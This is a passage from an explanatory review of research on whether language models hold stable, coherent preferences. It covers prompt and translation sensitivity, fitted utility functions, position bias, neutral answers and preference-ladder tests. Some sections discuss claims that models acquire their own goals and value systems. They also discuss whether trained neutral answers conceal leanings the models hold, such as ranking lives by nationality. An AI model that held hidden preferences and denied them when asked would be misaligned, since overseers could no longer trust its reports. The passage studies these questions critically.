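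Rewording had more effect. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues translated each version into German and back to vary its phrasing, GPT-3.5's 2.1-point shift to the right in Spanish disappeared. In English alone, rewording moved four of the models between 0.9 and 2.5 points to the right on economics. Leaving GPT-3.5 aside, changing the language moved the models about as much. The two sets of English answers were collected in separate sessions, so some of the difference may not come from the rewording. Still, a single translation of a single questionnaire can't show how much of a shift is due to the language.

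Averaging over many wordings gives a smaller figure. Debevc and colleagues did this in 14 languages and found that the choice of language typically moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Slovenian and Persian moved it about as much as French and German, so the shifts don't simply follow the amount of training text in each language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also describe a 2026 study in which Weeber and colleagues gave models 239 statements from voting advice websites in five Western European languages and found negligible differences overall. That study kept only the six of its 15 models that passed a robustness test, which would tend to leave the steadiest ones.

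Switzerland offers a better test of translation, because its government publishes the same referendum booklet in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave leading models short summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 per cent of the votes, Claude Opus 4.6 on 93.8 per cent, Llama 4 Maverick on 58.3 per cent and Mistral Large on 50 per cent. Mistral voted yes on 17 per cent of the proposals in German and 82 per cent in Romansh, though it refused to answer 42 per cent of the Romansh prompts.

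A model could score high on consistency in this test without holding a stable political view. Grok answered no to more than 80 per cent of the proposals in every language, so its answers would often have matched across languages whatever the proposals were. GPT-5.4 sided with the actual majority on 97.9 per cent of the votes and may have remembered the results. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the result on votes held after models came out, but the figures given are for Llama and Cohere's Command A. The low scores are easier to interpret, because Mistral and Llama often reversed their answers between official translations of the same proposals.

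Models also judge moral dilemmas differently in different languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that its translations largely kept the meaning, and concluded that translation alone could not explain the differences. The models generally matched human judgments best in English, even on dilemmas that Chinese speakers had judged. This suggests that some of the variation reflects weaker understanding in other languages. That would be a fault in expressing or applying a value rather than evidence of a different one.

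*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tests models by presenting a dilemma in one language and having them reason about it in another. If the verdict changes with the reasoning language while the text of the dilemma stays the same, the translation of the dilemma can't be the cause. In one example, a model supports a person's position in Chinese but not in English. Its English judgments give more weight to equality and its Chinese ones to loyalty.

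### Do newer models change their answers less?

Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that the match between original and reworded English rose from 0.81 for GPT-3.5 to 0.94 for GPT-4o, then barely changed for GPT-5.2. In Spanish, it rose steadily across the same three models, from 0.82 to 0.90 to 0.97. Differences between languages did not shrink as consistently. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the French shift became smaller on the social axis and larger on the economic one.

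A model's size seems to matter more reliably than its age. In the tests that *QSTN* describes, larger models were more robust to changes in the answer options. Aldahoul and colleagues found that option order had little effect on answers except in Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest model they tested. Debevc and colleagues compared different sizes of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 by the share of each model's answers that pointed to the libertarian left, which would be 50 per cent by chance. On economic questions, the share rose with size from 50 to 71 per cent in Gemma and from 55 to 67 per cent in Qwen. The smallest Gemma model scored almost exactly at chance under every condition, so its position near the centre of the political compass reflected no detectable leaning, not even a moderate one.

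The stability of a model's answers also depends on the kind of question. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), researchers had models vote for or against real parliamentary motions and then reworded the prompt. Smaller models sometimes changed their votes, but GPT-3.5, which had contradicted itself on 23 of the Political Compass propositions, was highly stable. A specific motion is probably less open to interpretation than a sweeping proposition such as "all authority should be questioned".

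We still can't assume that a new model's stated values will be stable. The version of Mistral Large whose answers reversed across languages on half the Swiss referendums came out in December 2025, and Barmettler tested it alongside GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### Which changes alter the question?

A reversal is evidence against a stable preference only if the two prompts mean the same thing. Researchers have often called a change to the prompt trivial when it might give a careful person good reason to answer differently.

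| Change | Is it a surface change? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the options, or answer with a number | Yes | The question and the available answers stay the same |
| "View" instead of "opinion" | Yes | The two words ask for the same thing |
| Ask for reasons before the rating | Yes, but it changes the process | The model's own reasoning becomes part of the text it works from |
| Use a longer scale | Only if it adds no new kind of answer | A five-point scale has a midpoint that a four-point scale lacks |
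| Translate the question | Only if the meaning survives | Some translated propositions make a different claim |
| Tick a box, or write an opinion piece | No | Writing persuasively is a different task from reporting an opinion |
| Change the role | No | People in different roles want different things |
| Ask about a principle, or about a particular bill | No | A bill has costs and details that a principle lacks |

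The change of role is the most open to dispute. Khan and colleagues chose a hiring manager, a job applicant and a career coach because they thought these roles should not lead to different opinions about a letter. But a manager may care whether someone will stay for ten years, while a coach mainly wants the client to get an interview. The role had its largest effect on the preference between long-term and short-term outlooks, where one would expect these interests to differ. Political answers also varied with role. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative of the models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested when it voted on bills as a member of Congress, and among the most liberal when it answered survey questions as a voter. The questions also differed, so the role may not explain all of the change.

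In Barmettler's results, the models agreed most with left-wing parties on a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to choose a party, but on referendums most models agreed most with the centre or centre-right. These positions can be consistent, since a person can want a higher minimum wage and still vote against a badly drafted law that would introduce one. However, Grok and Mistral rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates in German, which looks more like a general tendency to say no than a considered view of each proposal.

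Loaded terms also change the question, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) shows that they shift a model's answers towards the side that uses them. Adding a neutral option changes the question too, and Khan and colleagues tried this in a separate test.

Even a faithful translation can change the question. The Political Compass Test has seven propositions on "your country and the world", and asking them in French may suggest a different country than asking them in English. Naming the country in both versions would remove this ambiguity. If the model still gave opposite answers about Canada, for example, language would be the only difference between the two questions.

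## What is the evidence that preferences grow more coherent as models scale?

Most of the experiments described so far tested whether a single answer stays the same when the prompt changes. Mazeika and colleagues instead tested whether thousands of a model's answers are consistent with one another. They concluded that they are, and more so in more capable models.

Preferences are coherent in their sense if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, the model either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If both conditions hold, one can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the model always prefers the outcome with the higher number.

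### From forced choices to utilities

The 500 outcomes include the model receiving a kayak or $500,000, the model becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, the Federal Reserve raising interest rates and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones. They sent each forced-choice prompt ten times with the two outcomes in one order and ten times in the other, at temperature 1. If a model chose the kayak in 16 of the 20 replies, they recorded an 80 per cent preference for the kayak.

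Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about 20 times each, so Mazeika and colleagues used only some of them. They began with random pairs, fitted provisional utilities to the answers, and then added pairs that looked nearly tied or whose outcomes had rarely come up. They repeated this until they had 8,965 pairs.

No model's choices were perfectly consistent, so the researchers fitted a random utility model. It assumes that each option has a fixed score, that a random error is added to the score at each choice, and that the chooser picks the option with the higher total. Their version is Thurstonian, meaning that the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. It is named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who argued in *The Measurement of Value* that human values are subjective and need a subjective unit of measurement. He based that unit on how inconsistently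 people choose. If people choose one option over another 99 times in 100, the two are far apart, and if they choose it 55 times in 100, the two are close.

Each outcome gets a mean utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², which describes how much its utility wobbles from one comparison to the next. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

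where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Suppose *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The means differ by 1, and the square root of the summed variances is also 1, so the probability is Φ(1), or about 0.84. The fitted model expects *x* to win about 17 of the 20 replies. If *y*'s variance were 3.5 instead, the denominator would be 2 and the probability would fall to Φ(0.5), about 0.69, with the means unchanged.

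A computer searches for the 500 means and 500 variances that best reproduce the recorded percentages. In the fitted model, the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time whatever the variances, so there can't be a cycle in which *x* usually beats *y*, *y* usually beats *z* and *z* usually beats *x*. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) points out that this method assumes the noise reading, in which a language model has one underlying ranking and every departure from it is noise.

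### Six signs of coherence

Mazeika and colleagues looked for six signs of coherence. To see whether each one grew with scale, they correlated it with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. For measures of cycles or errors, a negative correlation supports their claim.

| Sign | What they measured | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | The share of the 20 replies that went to the more popular outcome, averaged over pairs | 0.87 |
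| Transitivity | How often three outcomes formed a cycle (on a logarithmic scale) | −0.79 |
| Fit to a utility function | How often the fitted utilities predicted the more popular outcome in pairs left out of the fitting | 0.76 |
| Expected utility | The gap between the utility of a gamble and the average utility of its prizes | −0.87 |
| Instrumental value | The gap between the utility of a situation and the value of what it tends to lead to | −0.56 |
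| Open-ended choice | How often a free-form answer named the option with the highest utility | 0.87 |

The paper uses decisiveness as a proxy for completeness. On average, GPT-4o gave 90.3 per cent of its replies to the outcome it chose more often. A simulated model that tossed a coin for every reply scored 58.7 per cent, because 20 tosses rarely split exactly ten to ten. Decisiveness is an imperfect measure of completeness, though. A model that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences but score about as badly as the coin. A model with no view on how a kayak compares with a rise in interest rates would have incomplete preferences, yet it could still score as decisive because the forced choice would hide the gap.

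To test transitivity, they drew random sets of three outcomes and checked for cycles. They state that cycles fell below 1 per cent in the largest models, but the only exact figure they give for a large model, GPT-4o's, works out at about 2.5 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the coin.

The fit to a utility function is the most direct test of the approach. Utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted which outcome it would choose more often in 92 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent for utilities fitted to the coin's choices. This measure checks only which outcome is preferred, so a predicted preference of 95 per cent counts as correct even if the true figure is 55 per cent. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) developed a stricter, formal test and applied it to head-to-head comparisons of chatbots' answers. A Thurstonian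 model described the data well for nine chatbots, but departures from it were significant for 21 or more. GPT-4o's choices covered 500 outcomes, so a strict test would probably find some departures there too, even though the utilities predict most of those choices.

Under expected utility theory, a gamble's utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If $100 has a utility of 0.4 for a model and $0 has a utility of −0.6, a 50–50 chance of each should have a utility of −0.1. The researchers asked models to compare gambles with ordinary outcomes, fitted utilities to the gambles, and measured how far these fell from the averages. The gap shrank as MMLU scores rose. It also shrank, with a weaker correlation of −0.68, when the prompt didn't state the odds. For instance, the utility of a Democrat winning the presidency in 2028 was close to the average for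 the likely candidates, weighted by their chances. The fitting method does not guarantee this result, because the outcomes' utilities came from how often models chose one sure outcome over another, and the gambles were separate questions.

To test for instrumental value, the researchers wrote 20 short scenarios. In one, Bob can work hard for a promotion, which gives him a 70 per cent chance of getting it and a 30 per cent chance of burning out. If he doesn't, the chances are 20 and 80 per cent. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout −1, working hard should be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and not working hard −0.6. The more capable models' utilities came closer to this pattern, though the correlation is the weakest in the table. When the researchers swapped in unrealistic odds, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the fit was poor and hardly varied with MMLU score. This is some evidence that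 the utilities track causes and effects, but it could also mean that the models learned from ordinary text that working hard is good.

The last sign comes from open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. This is the only one of the six tests that doesn't use the A-or-B format. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Even the best models gave a different answer in up to 40 per cent of cases. These are also still stated preferences, because the model only writes an answer.

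### How fine is the ranking?

A model with only coarse preferences can seem far more coherent than one that chooses at random. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into six equal tiers, from catastrophes at the bottom to great benefits for humanity at the top. It always prefers the outcome in the higher tier, but chooses at random each time when both are in the same tier. About one pair in six falls within a tier, so its utilities would predict about 92 per cent of its choices. A cycle could arise only if all three outcomes came from the same tier, which happens in about one in 36 random draws of three.

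| Measure | GPT-4o | Imaginary model with six tiers | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share for the more popular outcome | 90.3% | 93% | 58.7% |
| Choices that the utilities predict | 92.0% | 92% | 50.3% |
| Cycles | 2.5% | 0.9% | 33% |

The imaginary model does about as well as GPT-4o on all three measures. GPT-4o's real ranking is probably finer than the imaginary model's in places. For example, Mazeika and colleagues found that its utilities for growing amounts of wellbeing rise along a smooth curve. But their headline figures fit just as well with a ranking that is stable when options differ greatly and barely distinguishes between options that are close together. A model can easily have a stable preference for $500,000 over an asteroid strike. The prompt-sensitive answers in the previous section came from questions about taxes, euthanasia and foreign policy, where a model may rank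 two defensible answers close together.

### Do the utilities survive rewording?

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether surface changes affect the utilities by refitting them under each change and correlating the old and new means across outcomes.

| Change | What they varied |
|---|---|
| Language | English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish |
| Syntax | Capital letters, punctuation, spacing and typing errors |
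| Framing | "Which option do you prefer?" or "Which of these choices would you select?" |
| Labels | A and B, Red and Blue, Alpha and Beta, 1 and 2, and others |
| Long context | The question on its own, or after a long extract from a software-repair task |

They report high correlations throughout, compared with a baseline of randomly generated rankings. In the long-context test, they tracked the utilities of seven outcomes as they revealed more of the software task, and found little drift. Changing the temperature also made little difference, with correlations above 0.99. These results fit the noise reading, which predicts that averages over different sets of wordings will agree.

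However, they ran these checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both are OpenAI models, and neither is among the small models whose answers other researchers found most sensitive to wording and option order. The checks therefore can't show that robustness grows with scale or that it holds for Llama or Qwen.

A high correlation also allows many reversals. If the utilities roughly follow a bell curve, two sets that correlate at 0.9 will order 14 per cent of pairs differently, and two that correlate at 0.99 will order 4 or 5 per cent differently. Most of the reversals will be between outcomes with similar utilities. A researcher who asked about one of those pairs in two languages could see the answer flip while the overall ranking barely changed.

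All five changes also kept the same basic task, a forced choice between two described outcomes. In Röttger and colleagues' experiments, the large shifts came when a model went from ticking a box to writing an opinion piece. Mazeika and colleagues didn't test that kind of change in these checks.

### Does always picking "A" signal indifference?

Even large models sometimes choose by position. In pairs where neither outcome won 70 per cent of the replies, Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to pick "A" whichever outcome it stood for, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They argue that the models have learned to do this to express indifference when a prompt doesn't let them say so.

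Their example is a choice between $3,000 and a car. GPT-4o picked "A" whether A was the money or the car. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car in both orders. So GPT-4o was taking the content of the options into account. Its preference switched from the car to the money somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000, and near that point it picked "A" whichever option that was.

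They also compared fitting utilities with and without averaging over the two orders, across many models. With averaging, a model that answers "A" in both orders counts as having a 50–50 preference. Averaging clearly improved the prediction of held-out choices, which they call "strong evidence" that order effects are a way of indicating neutrality.

The better fit doesn't show this, because another explanation also predicts it. The model may have a preference on the close pairs too, but its tendency to pick "A" may outweigh that preference. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on using language models as judges, describes this tendency as a fixed bonus added to the score of whichever option comes first (or a penalty, if the model favours the second).

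Suppose GPT-4o gives $3,000 a score 0.8 points higher than the car's, and labelling an option "A" adds 4 points to its score. Under the usual rule for turning scores into probabilities, the model will choose the money 99 per cent of the time when the money is A and 4 per cent of the time when it is B. The average is 52 per cent, which looks like indifference, but without the label bonus the model would choose the money 69 per cent of the time. Now suppose $10,000 scores 8 points above the car and $1,000 scores 8 points below it. The bonus is too small to reverse these preferences, so the model makes the same choice in both orders at least 98 per cent of the time. A model that prefers $3,000 to the car can therefore produce every result in the example.

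Averaging would improve the fit in this case too. If researchers ask in only one order, the answers to close pairs depend on which outcome came first, and no set of utilities can predict that. Averaging removes the effect of position, whatever its cause.

It can also hide strong preferences. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), which tested whether models favour text written by other models, gives the example of a model that takes the first item 80 per cent of the time regardless of content and picks the machine-written text in 90 per cent of the remaining cases. Averaged over both orders, it picks the machine-written text 58 per cent of the time, though its preference could be as high as 90 per cent.

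Other findings about position effects are mixed. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two options are of similar quality. Both explanations predict this, since a bonus for coming first will mostly tip close calls. But Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), who tried to separate harmless tie-breaking from distorted judgment in *Fragile Preferences*, found that order effects can make models pick a strictly worse option, which an indifferent model breaking a tie would not do. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option. By Mazeika and colleagues' argument, it was indifferent to everything in that experiment, but it seems more likely that it was not comparing the options at all.

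Raising the money in small steps could separate the two explanations. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent at $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders, since $3,100 is better than $3,000. If it keeps picking "A" from $2,000 up to $5,000, it can't be indifferent at every step and still prefer more money to less. Over that range, its preference would be too weak to overcome its habit of picking "A", or it would have no settled way of comparing cars with money. The three amounts in the published example are too far apart to tell which explanation is right.

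Mazeika and colleagues' fallback argument is more convincing. They write that, whatever the order effects mean, what matters is whether the utilities predict choices well once those effects are averaged out. GPT-4o's do. A pair decided entirely by position scores 50 per cent, so GPT-4o's average of 90.3 per cent means that position could fully decide at most about one pair in five. On the absence reading, position or wording should settle the answer to every question, which did not happen with GPT-4o.

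### Does coherence rise with scale in other tests?

"Scale" in these results means a higher MMLU score. The results come from different models, not one model trained at several sizes. The models vary in size, age, training data and developer, and any of these could affect coherence. MMLU is also a multiple-choice exam. A weak model that tends to answer "A" whatever the question will do badly on it and will also look incoherent when choosing between outcomes. Part of the trend may therefore reflect how well models handle multiple-choice questions.

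Wang and colleagues found evidence of this when they had models choose tasks and carry them out. When the models chose between questions from Quora, cycles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67. They also checked this against six other measures of capability. When they removed the models with strong position biases, leaving 14, the correlation weakened to −0.60 and the rank correlation was no longer significant. On a set of professional tasks, the trend in cycles after the same step was weak and not significant (−0.25, with 13 models). Wang and colleagues rightly remark that a model with a strong position bias is incoherent in either case, but a model that learns to ignore position has not necessarily acquired any new values.

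Several other groups have run related tests:

- *Economic choices.* In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), transitivity ran from 0.957 for Qwen 3 8B to a perfect 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's leading models. A model with eight billion weights was thus already close to the maximum. All but one of the open models favoured the first option on the menu, which the researchers had to correct for.
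- *Pleasant and unpleasant conversations.* Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, reviews a study by Ren and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on *Utility Engineering*. They showed 56 models pairs of conversations and asked which had made the model happier. The choices again became more coherent with scale. Models also rated single conversations from 1 to 7, and these ratings agreed only moderately with the paired choices, with an average correlation of 0.47, though the agreement was better in more capable models.
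- *Graded outcomes.* In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), researchers used the same forced choices on ladders of graded statements and counted how often a model picked the higher step. They point out that a high score would not show that the model ranks those steps coherently against statements from outside the ladder.

The finding that capable models choose coherently has held up well. The evidence that coherence grows steadily with scale is weaker, because the result depends on which questions a study asks and which weak models it includes.

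### Stated choices and "value systems"

Mazeika and colleagues measured which of two described outcomes a model said it would prefer, and inferred that "value systems" have emerged in AI systems. One of their diagrams makes a stronger claim, that AIs acquire their own goals and values. To support the inference, they showed that probes of some models' activations could predict the utilities they had fitted to these preferences. They also used the utilities to calculate how many lives in one country a model would trade for one in another, but other researchers dispute this calculation.

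The NeurIPS version describes the result more narrowly, as showing that models have meaningful values "in a decision-theoretic sense". This claim is easier to defend, because a utility function can summarise any complete and transitive set of choices, whatever produced them. For example, a shop assistant who always recommends the more expensive of two kettles makes transitive choices, but we couldn't tell from those choices whether the assistant likes expensive kettles, earns a commission or is following the manager's instructions.

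The outcomes are sometimes hard to interpret. A language model can't receive a kayak, so a model that prefers the kayak to $10 may be answering as a typical person would, or as the assistant it has learned to play. The prompts also don't specify the current state of the world, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge. A model that believes doctors have already cured cancer might give a low utility to the news that cancer has been cured, which would reflect its belief about medicine, not how much it values health.

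They also added a line to the prompt telling the model that it was Joe Biden, or another politician, and fitted utilities to its choices as before. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Changing one line of the prompt could therefore produce a very different ranking from the same weights. The ranking that a model gives without such a line may be its own, or it may belong to the persona that post-training has made the default.

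## Why do some tests find coherent preferences and others do not?

The conflict can't come only from studying different models, because GPT-4o appears on both sides. Khan and colleagues found that its survey answers changed when they reversed the order of the options, while Mazeika and colleagues found that one set of utilities predicted 92 per cent of its choices between outcomes. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes the same split across the field, in which questionnaires tend to give unstable results and fitted utility models, which treat leftover inconsistency as random variation, tend to give coherent ones.

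### What each test measures

| Test | What the researchers ask | What counts against coherence | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording (Röttger and colleagues) | Does the model agree with a proposition? | An answer that reverses | Whether the answer was a close call |
| Average shift (Khan and colleagues) | How does the model rate many survey items? | A change in the average rating | Whether the model still ranks the items in the same order |
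| Fitted utilities (Mazeika and colleagues) | Which of two outcomes does the model prefer? | A choice that the overall ranking fails to predict | A change that affects both options equally |
| Ladders (*Incoherent Values?*) | Does the model choose an outcome more often as the outcome improves? | Any drop from one step to the next | How large the drop is |

Unlike a ranking, a questionnaire score depends on where a model draws the line between agreeing and disagreeing. Suppose a model supports a higher minimum wage with a strength of 0.3 and legal abortion with a strength of 1.2, and agrees with anything above zero. A wording that lowers both by 0.5 will make it disagree with a higher minimum wage, but it will still rank legal abortion higher. A shift like this across all issues could explain why GPT-3.5's reversals between multiple choice and opinion pieces, in Röttger and colleagues' experiment,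 all went in the same direction. A test of rankings could miss such a shift completely.

### What happens when a model may answer "no preference"

Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan and colleagues suspected that this result depended on the lack of a neutral option. Using the same 11 countries, they asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another. In one version, it answered on a four-point scale from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B". The other version added "No preference" in the middle. They asked about every pair in both orders and ran the test three times at temperature 1.

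On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as in the original experiment. On the five-point scale, it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored 0.5.

Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, whereas Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates, and an exchange rate can turn a slight leaning into a large number. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives:

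$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

Here *b* is the utility of one life, and *a* describes how fast utility grows with the number of lives. If *a* is the same for both countries, the number of American lives that match one Japanese life is

$$N=e^{(b_{\text{Japan}}-b_{\text{US}})/a}$$

With invented values of 0.2 for *a* and 0.46 for the difference between the two *b*s, the exchange rate is about ten to one. But if each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the same difference gives only a 68 per cent chance of choosing the Japanese life over the American one in the Thurstonian model. The rate is large because doubling the number of lives adds only 0.14 to utility.

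It is harder to tell whether GPT-4o's neutral answers showed its real attitude or a trained refusal to rank people by nationality. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated the second reading, warning that a model may deny such a preference when asked outright and that the ranking appears only across many choices. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, similarly argues that post-training teaches models to hedge when asked for any value judgment, and that a forced choice avoids the hedging. The uniformity of GPT-4o's answers also fits this reading, because a model reporting slight leanings at temperature 1 should sometimes choose "Somewhat prefer", and GPT-4o never did.

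Other evidence favours taking neutral answers at face value. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged pairs of answers both by scoring each answer out of ten and by picking a winner. The scores for the two answers differed on average by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both models still picked winners, but on many questions where the scores were almost equal, the winner often changed when the researchers asked again. A forced choice can therefore produce a winner even when the model scores the two answers almost equally.

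*Mind the Gap* suggests that neutral answers carry information. It let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing abstract values, and they did so between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. A ranking of the values based only on the remaining answers matched the models' forced picks in moral dilemmas much better than a ranking based on forced answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The neutral answers seem to have marked the comparisons where a model's leaning was too weak to carry over to other situations, as an honest "no preference" should. However, some models gave neutral answers to almost everything, which looks more like a habit. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero for many models because too few decisive picks remained.

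Varying the number of lives could help distinguish the two readings. A model that values all lives equally should have no preference between saving one person in one country and one in another, but it should prefer saving two people to saving one, whatever their countries. A model that has learned to avoid ranking nationalities might still answer "No preference" when the numbers differ. Khan and colleagues compared only one life with one life.

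Training alone doesn't make a neutral answer insincere, since training also produced every other preference the model has. It doesn't make the forced leanings meaningless either. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* describes an audit in which GPT-4o-mini compared places in pairs 20.3 million times and was 97 per cent consistent when the order changed. Most plausibly, GPT-4o has a mild leaning that shows up when it must choose, and a much stronger disposition to treat lives equally when it can answer neutrally. The claim that it values one Japanese life as much as ten American ones exaggerates the leaning and omits this stronger disposition.

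### Making an outcome better or worse

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested whether a model's choices change sensibly as an outcome improves. If a model prefers outcome A to an unrelated outcome B, and prefers A+, an improved version of A, to A itself, it should also prefer A+ to B. If it chooses B over A+, its preferences form a cycle.

*Incoherent Values?* uses outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. One ladder on the paper's website is built from "A human is happy for ten minutes." Its bottom step is a faint flicker of contentment, and its top step is a happiness more intense than anything the person has felt before. After an audit, 100 ladders remained.

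Each model had to choose between every step and each of the same 30 comparison statements, ten times in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose each of the seven steps of one ladder over one statement. A curve is strictly monotonic if it never falls from one step to the next. One of GLM-4.5 Hybrid's curves, which compared the ten minutes of happiness with saving an alligator from death, failed this test because the model chose happiness less often at step 4 than at step 3, and less often at step 7 than at step 6.

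Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 per cent of curves were strictly monotonic, but the overall trend was strong. The best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls explained an average of 93 per cent of the variation in win rates, and a separate test found a significant rise in 77.2 per cent of curves. Knowing the step also helped to predict held-out choices on 95 per cent of the ladders.

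The table gives the results for the six models tested both with and without reasoning. The last two columns show how often a model picked the better of two steps when it saw both side by side.

| Model | Monotonic curves, no reasoning | Monotonic curves, reasoning | Better step chosen, no reasoning | Better step chosen, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% | 98.5% |
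| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 97.7% | 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 98.6% | 97.5% |

Reasoning raised the share of monotonic curves by 17 to 33 points in the three GPT-5.4 models. In the other models it raised the share by a few points, except in GLM-4.5 Hybrid, where the share fell by nine. Larger models did not reliably score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini outscored the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0 per cent, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning.

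### How much weight can the ladder results bear?

Strict monotonicity is a demanding standard because each curve has six steps, and a single dip of any size fails the whole curve. If every step had an independent 8 per cent chance of a dip, about 60 per cent of curves would pass, which is close to the average result of 59.5 per cent. That average is therefore compatible with choices that move in the expected direction at more than nine steps in ten. Seven different win rates in random order would pass once in 5,040 tries.

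The standard is also lenient in that a flat curve passes. A model that always answered "A" would produce a win rate of exactly half at every step and score 100 per cent. None of these models did that, but Opus 4.6, which scored highest, had notably flat curves. With reasoning on, only 58 per cent of its curves rose significantly, the lowest share of any configuration.

Ajayi and colleagues also ran every prompt at temperature zero. They observe that models chose decisively in each comparison, but that the choices were inconsistent with each other. At temperature zero, though, even a near tie looks decisive, so some of the dips may come from near ties that a small difference in wording reversed.

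Language models did most of the work of building the ladders. Opus 4.6 screened the outcomes and wrote the steps, and human reviewers then picked out 35 ladders for revision. GPT-5.5 audited the resulting 146 ladders three times. In two audits it had to agree with the intended order of the steps, and in the third it judged whether each step changed only the property that the ladder was meant to vary. Nine ladders clearly passed the third audit, 22 failed, and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers dropped only the failures at that stage, so at least 91 of the final 100 ladders had not clearly passed. This matters because a step can change more than the intended property, as when the top step of the happiness ladder adds involuntary laughter or tears to more intense happiness.

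The side-by-side comparisons offer some protection, since they show whether the tested models themselves accept the order of the steps. On average they did so 97.3 per cent of the time. But that figure covers all 21 pairs of steps on a ladder, and only six of those pairs are neighbours. If all the disagreements were about neighbouring steps, models would have rejected the intended order for about 9 per cent of neighbouring pairs. Dips at roughly that rate would produce the average score, so on average the dips could reflect steps that the models did not see as improvements.

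The result for GPT-5.4 without reasoning is harder to explain in this way. The model picked the better step 99.0 per cent of the time, so it can have rejected the order of at most 3.5 per cent of neighbouring steps, but its score of 41.3 per cent implies dips at around 14 per cent of steps. For this model at least, choices between the steps and other statements often conflicted with an order that it accepted when it saw the steps together.

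### How averaging hides reversals

Imagine a model that has a fixed score for every outcome. Each wording of the prompt raises or lowers each score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and the model picks the outcome with the higher total. If two outcomes are *d* apart, a single wording will favour the lower-scoring one with probability

$$p=\Phi\left(\frac{-d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

and two wordings will disagree with each other with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaging over 25 wordings makes the random part five times smaller. The last two rows of the table cover whole lists of outcomes whose scores follow a bell curve.

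| What the researchers compare | Two single wordings disagree | Two averages of 25 wordings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A pair 0.2 apart | 49% | 36% |
| A pair 1 apart | 36% | Under 0.1% |
| A pair 3 apart | 3% | Almost never |
| All pairs in a wide list (standard deviation 3) | 14% | 3% |
| All pairs in a narrow list (standard deviation 0.5) | 44% | 17% |

For the wide list, the rankings from two single wordings correlate at 0.90, and the two averages correlate at above 0.99. A researcher looking at the whole ranking would call the model's preferences stable. Another researcher, testing two outcomes 0.2 apart, would see the answer reverse about half the time when the question was reworded. Both would be right. Wording affects this model equally in every row.

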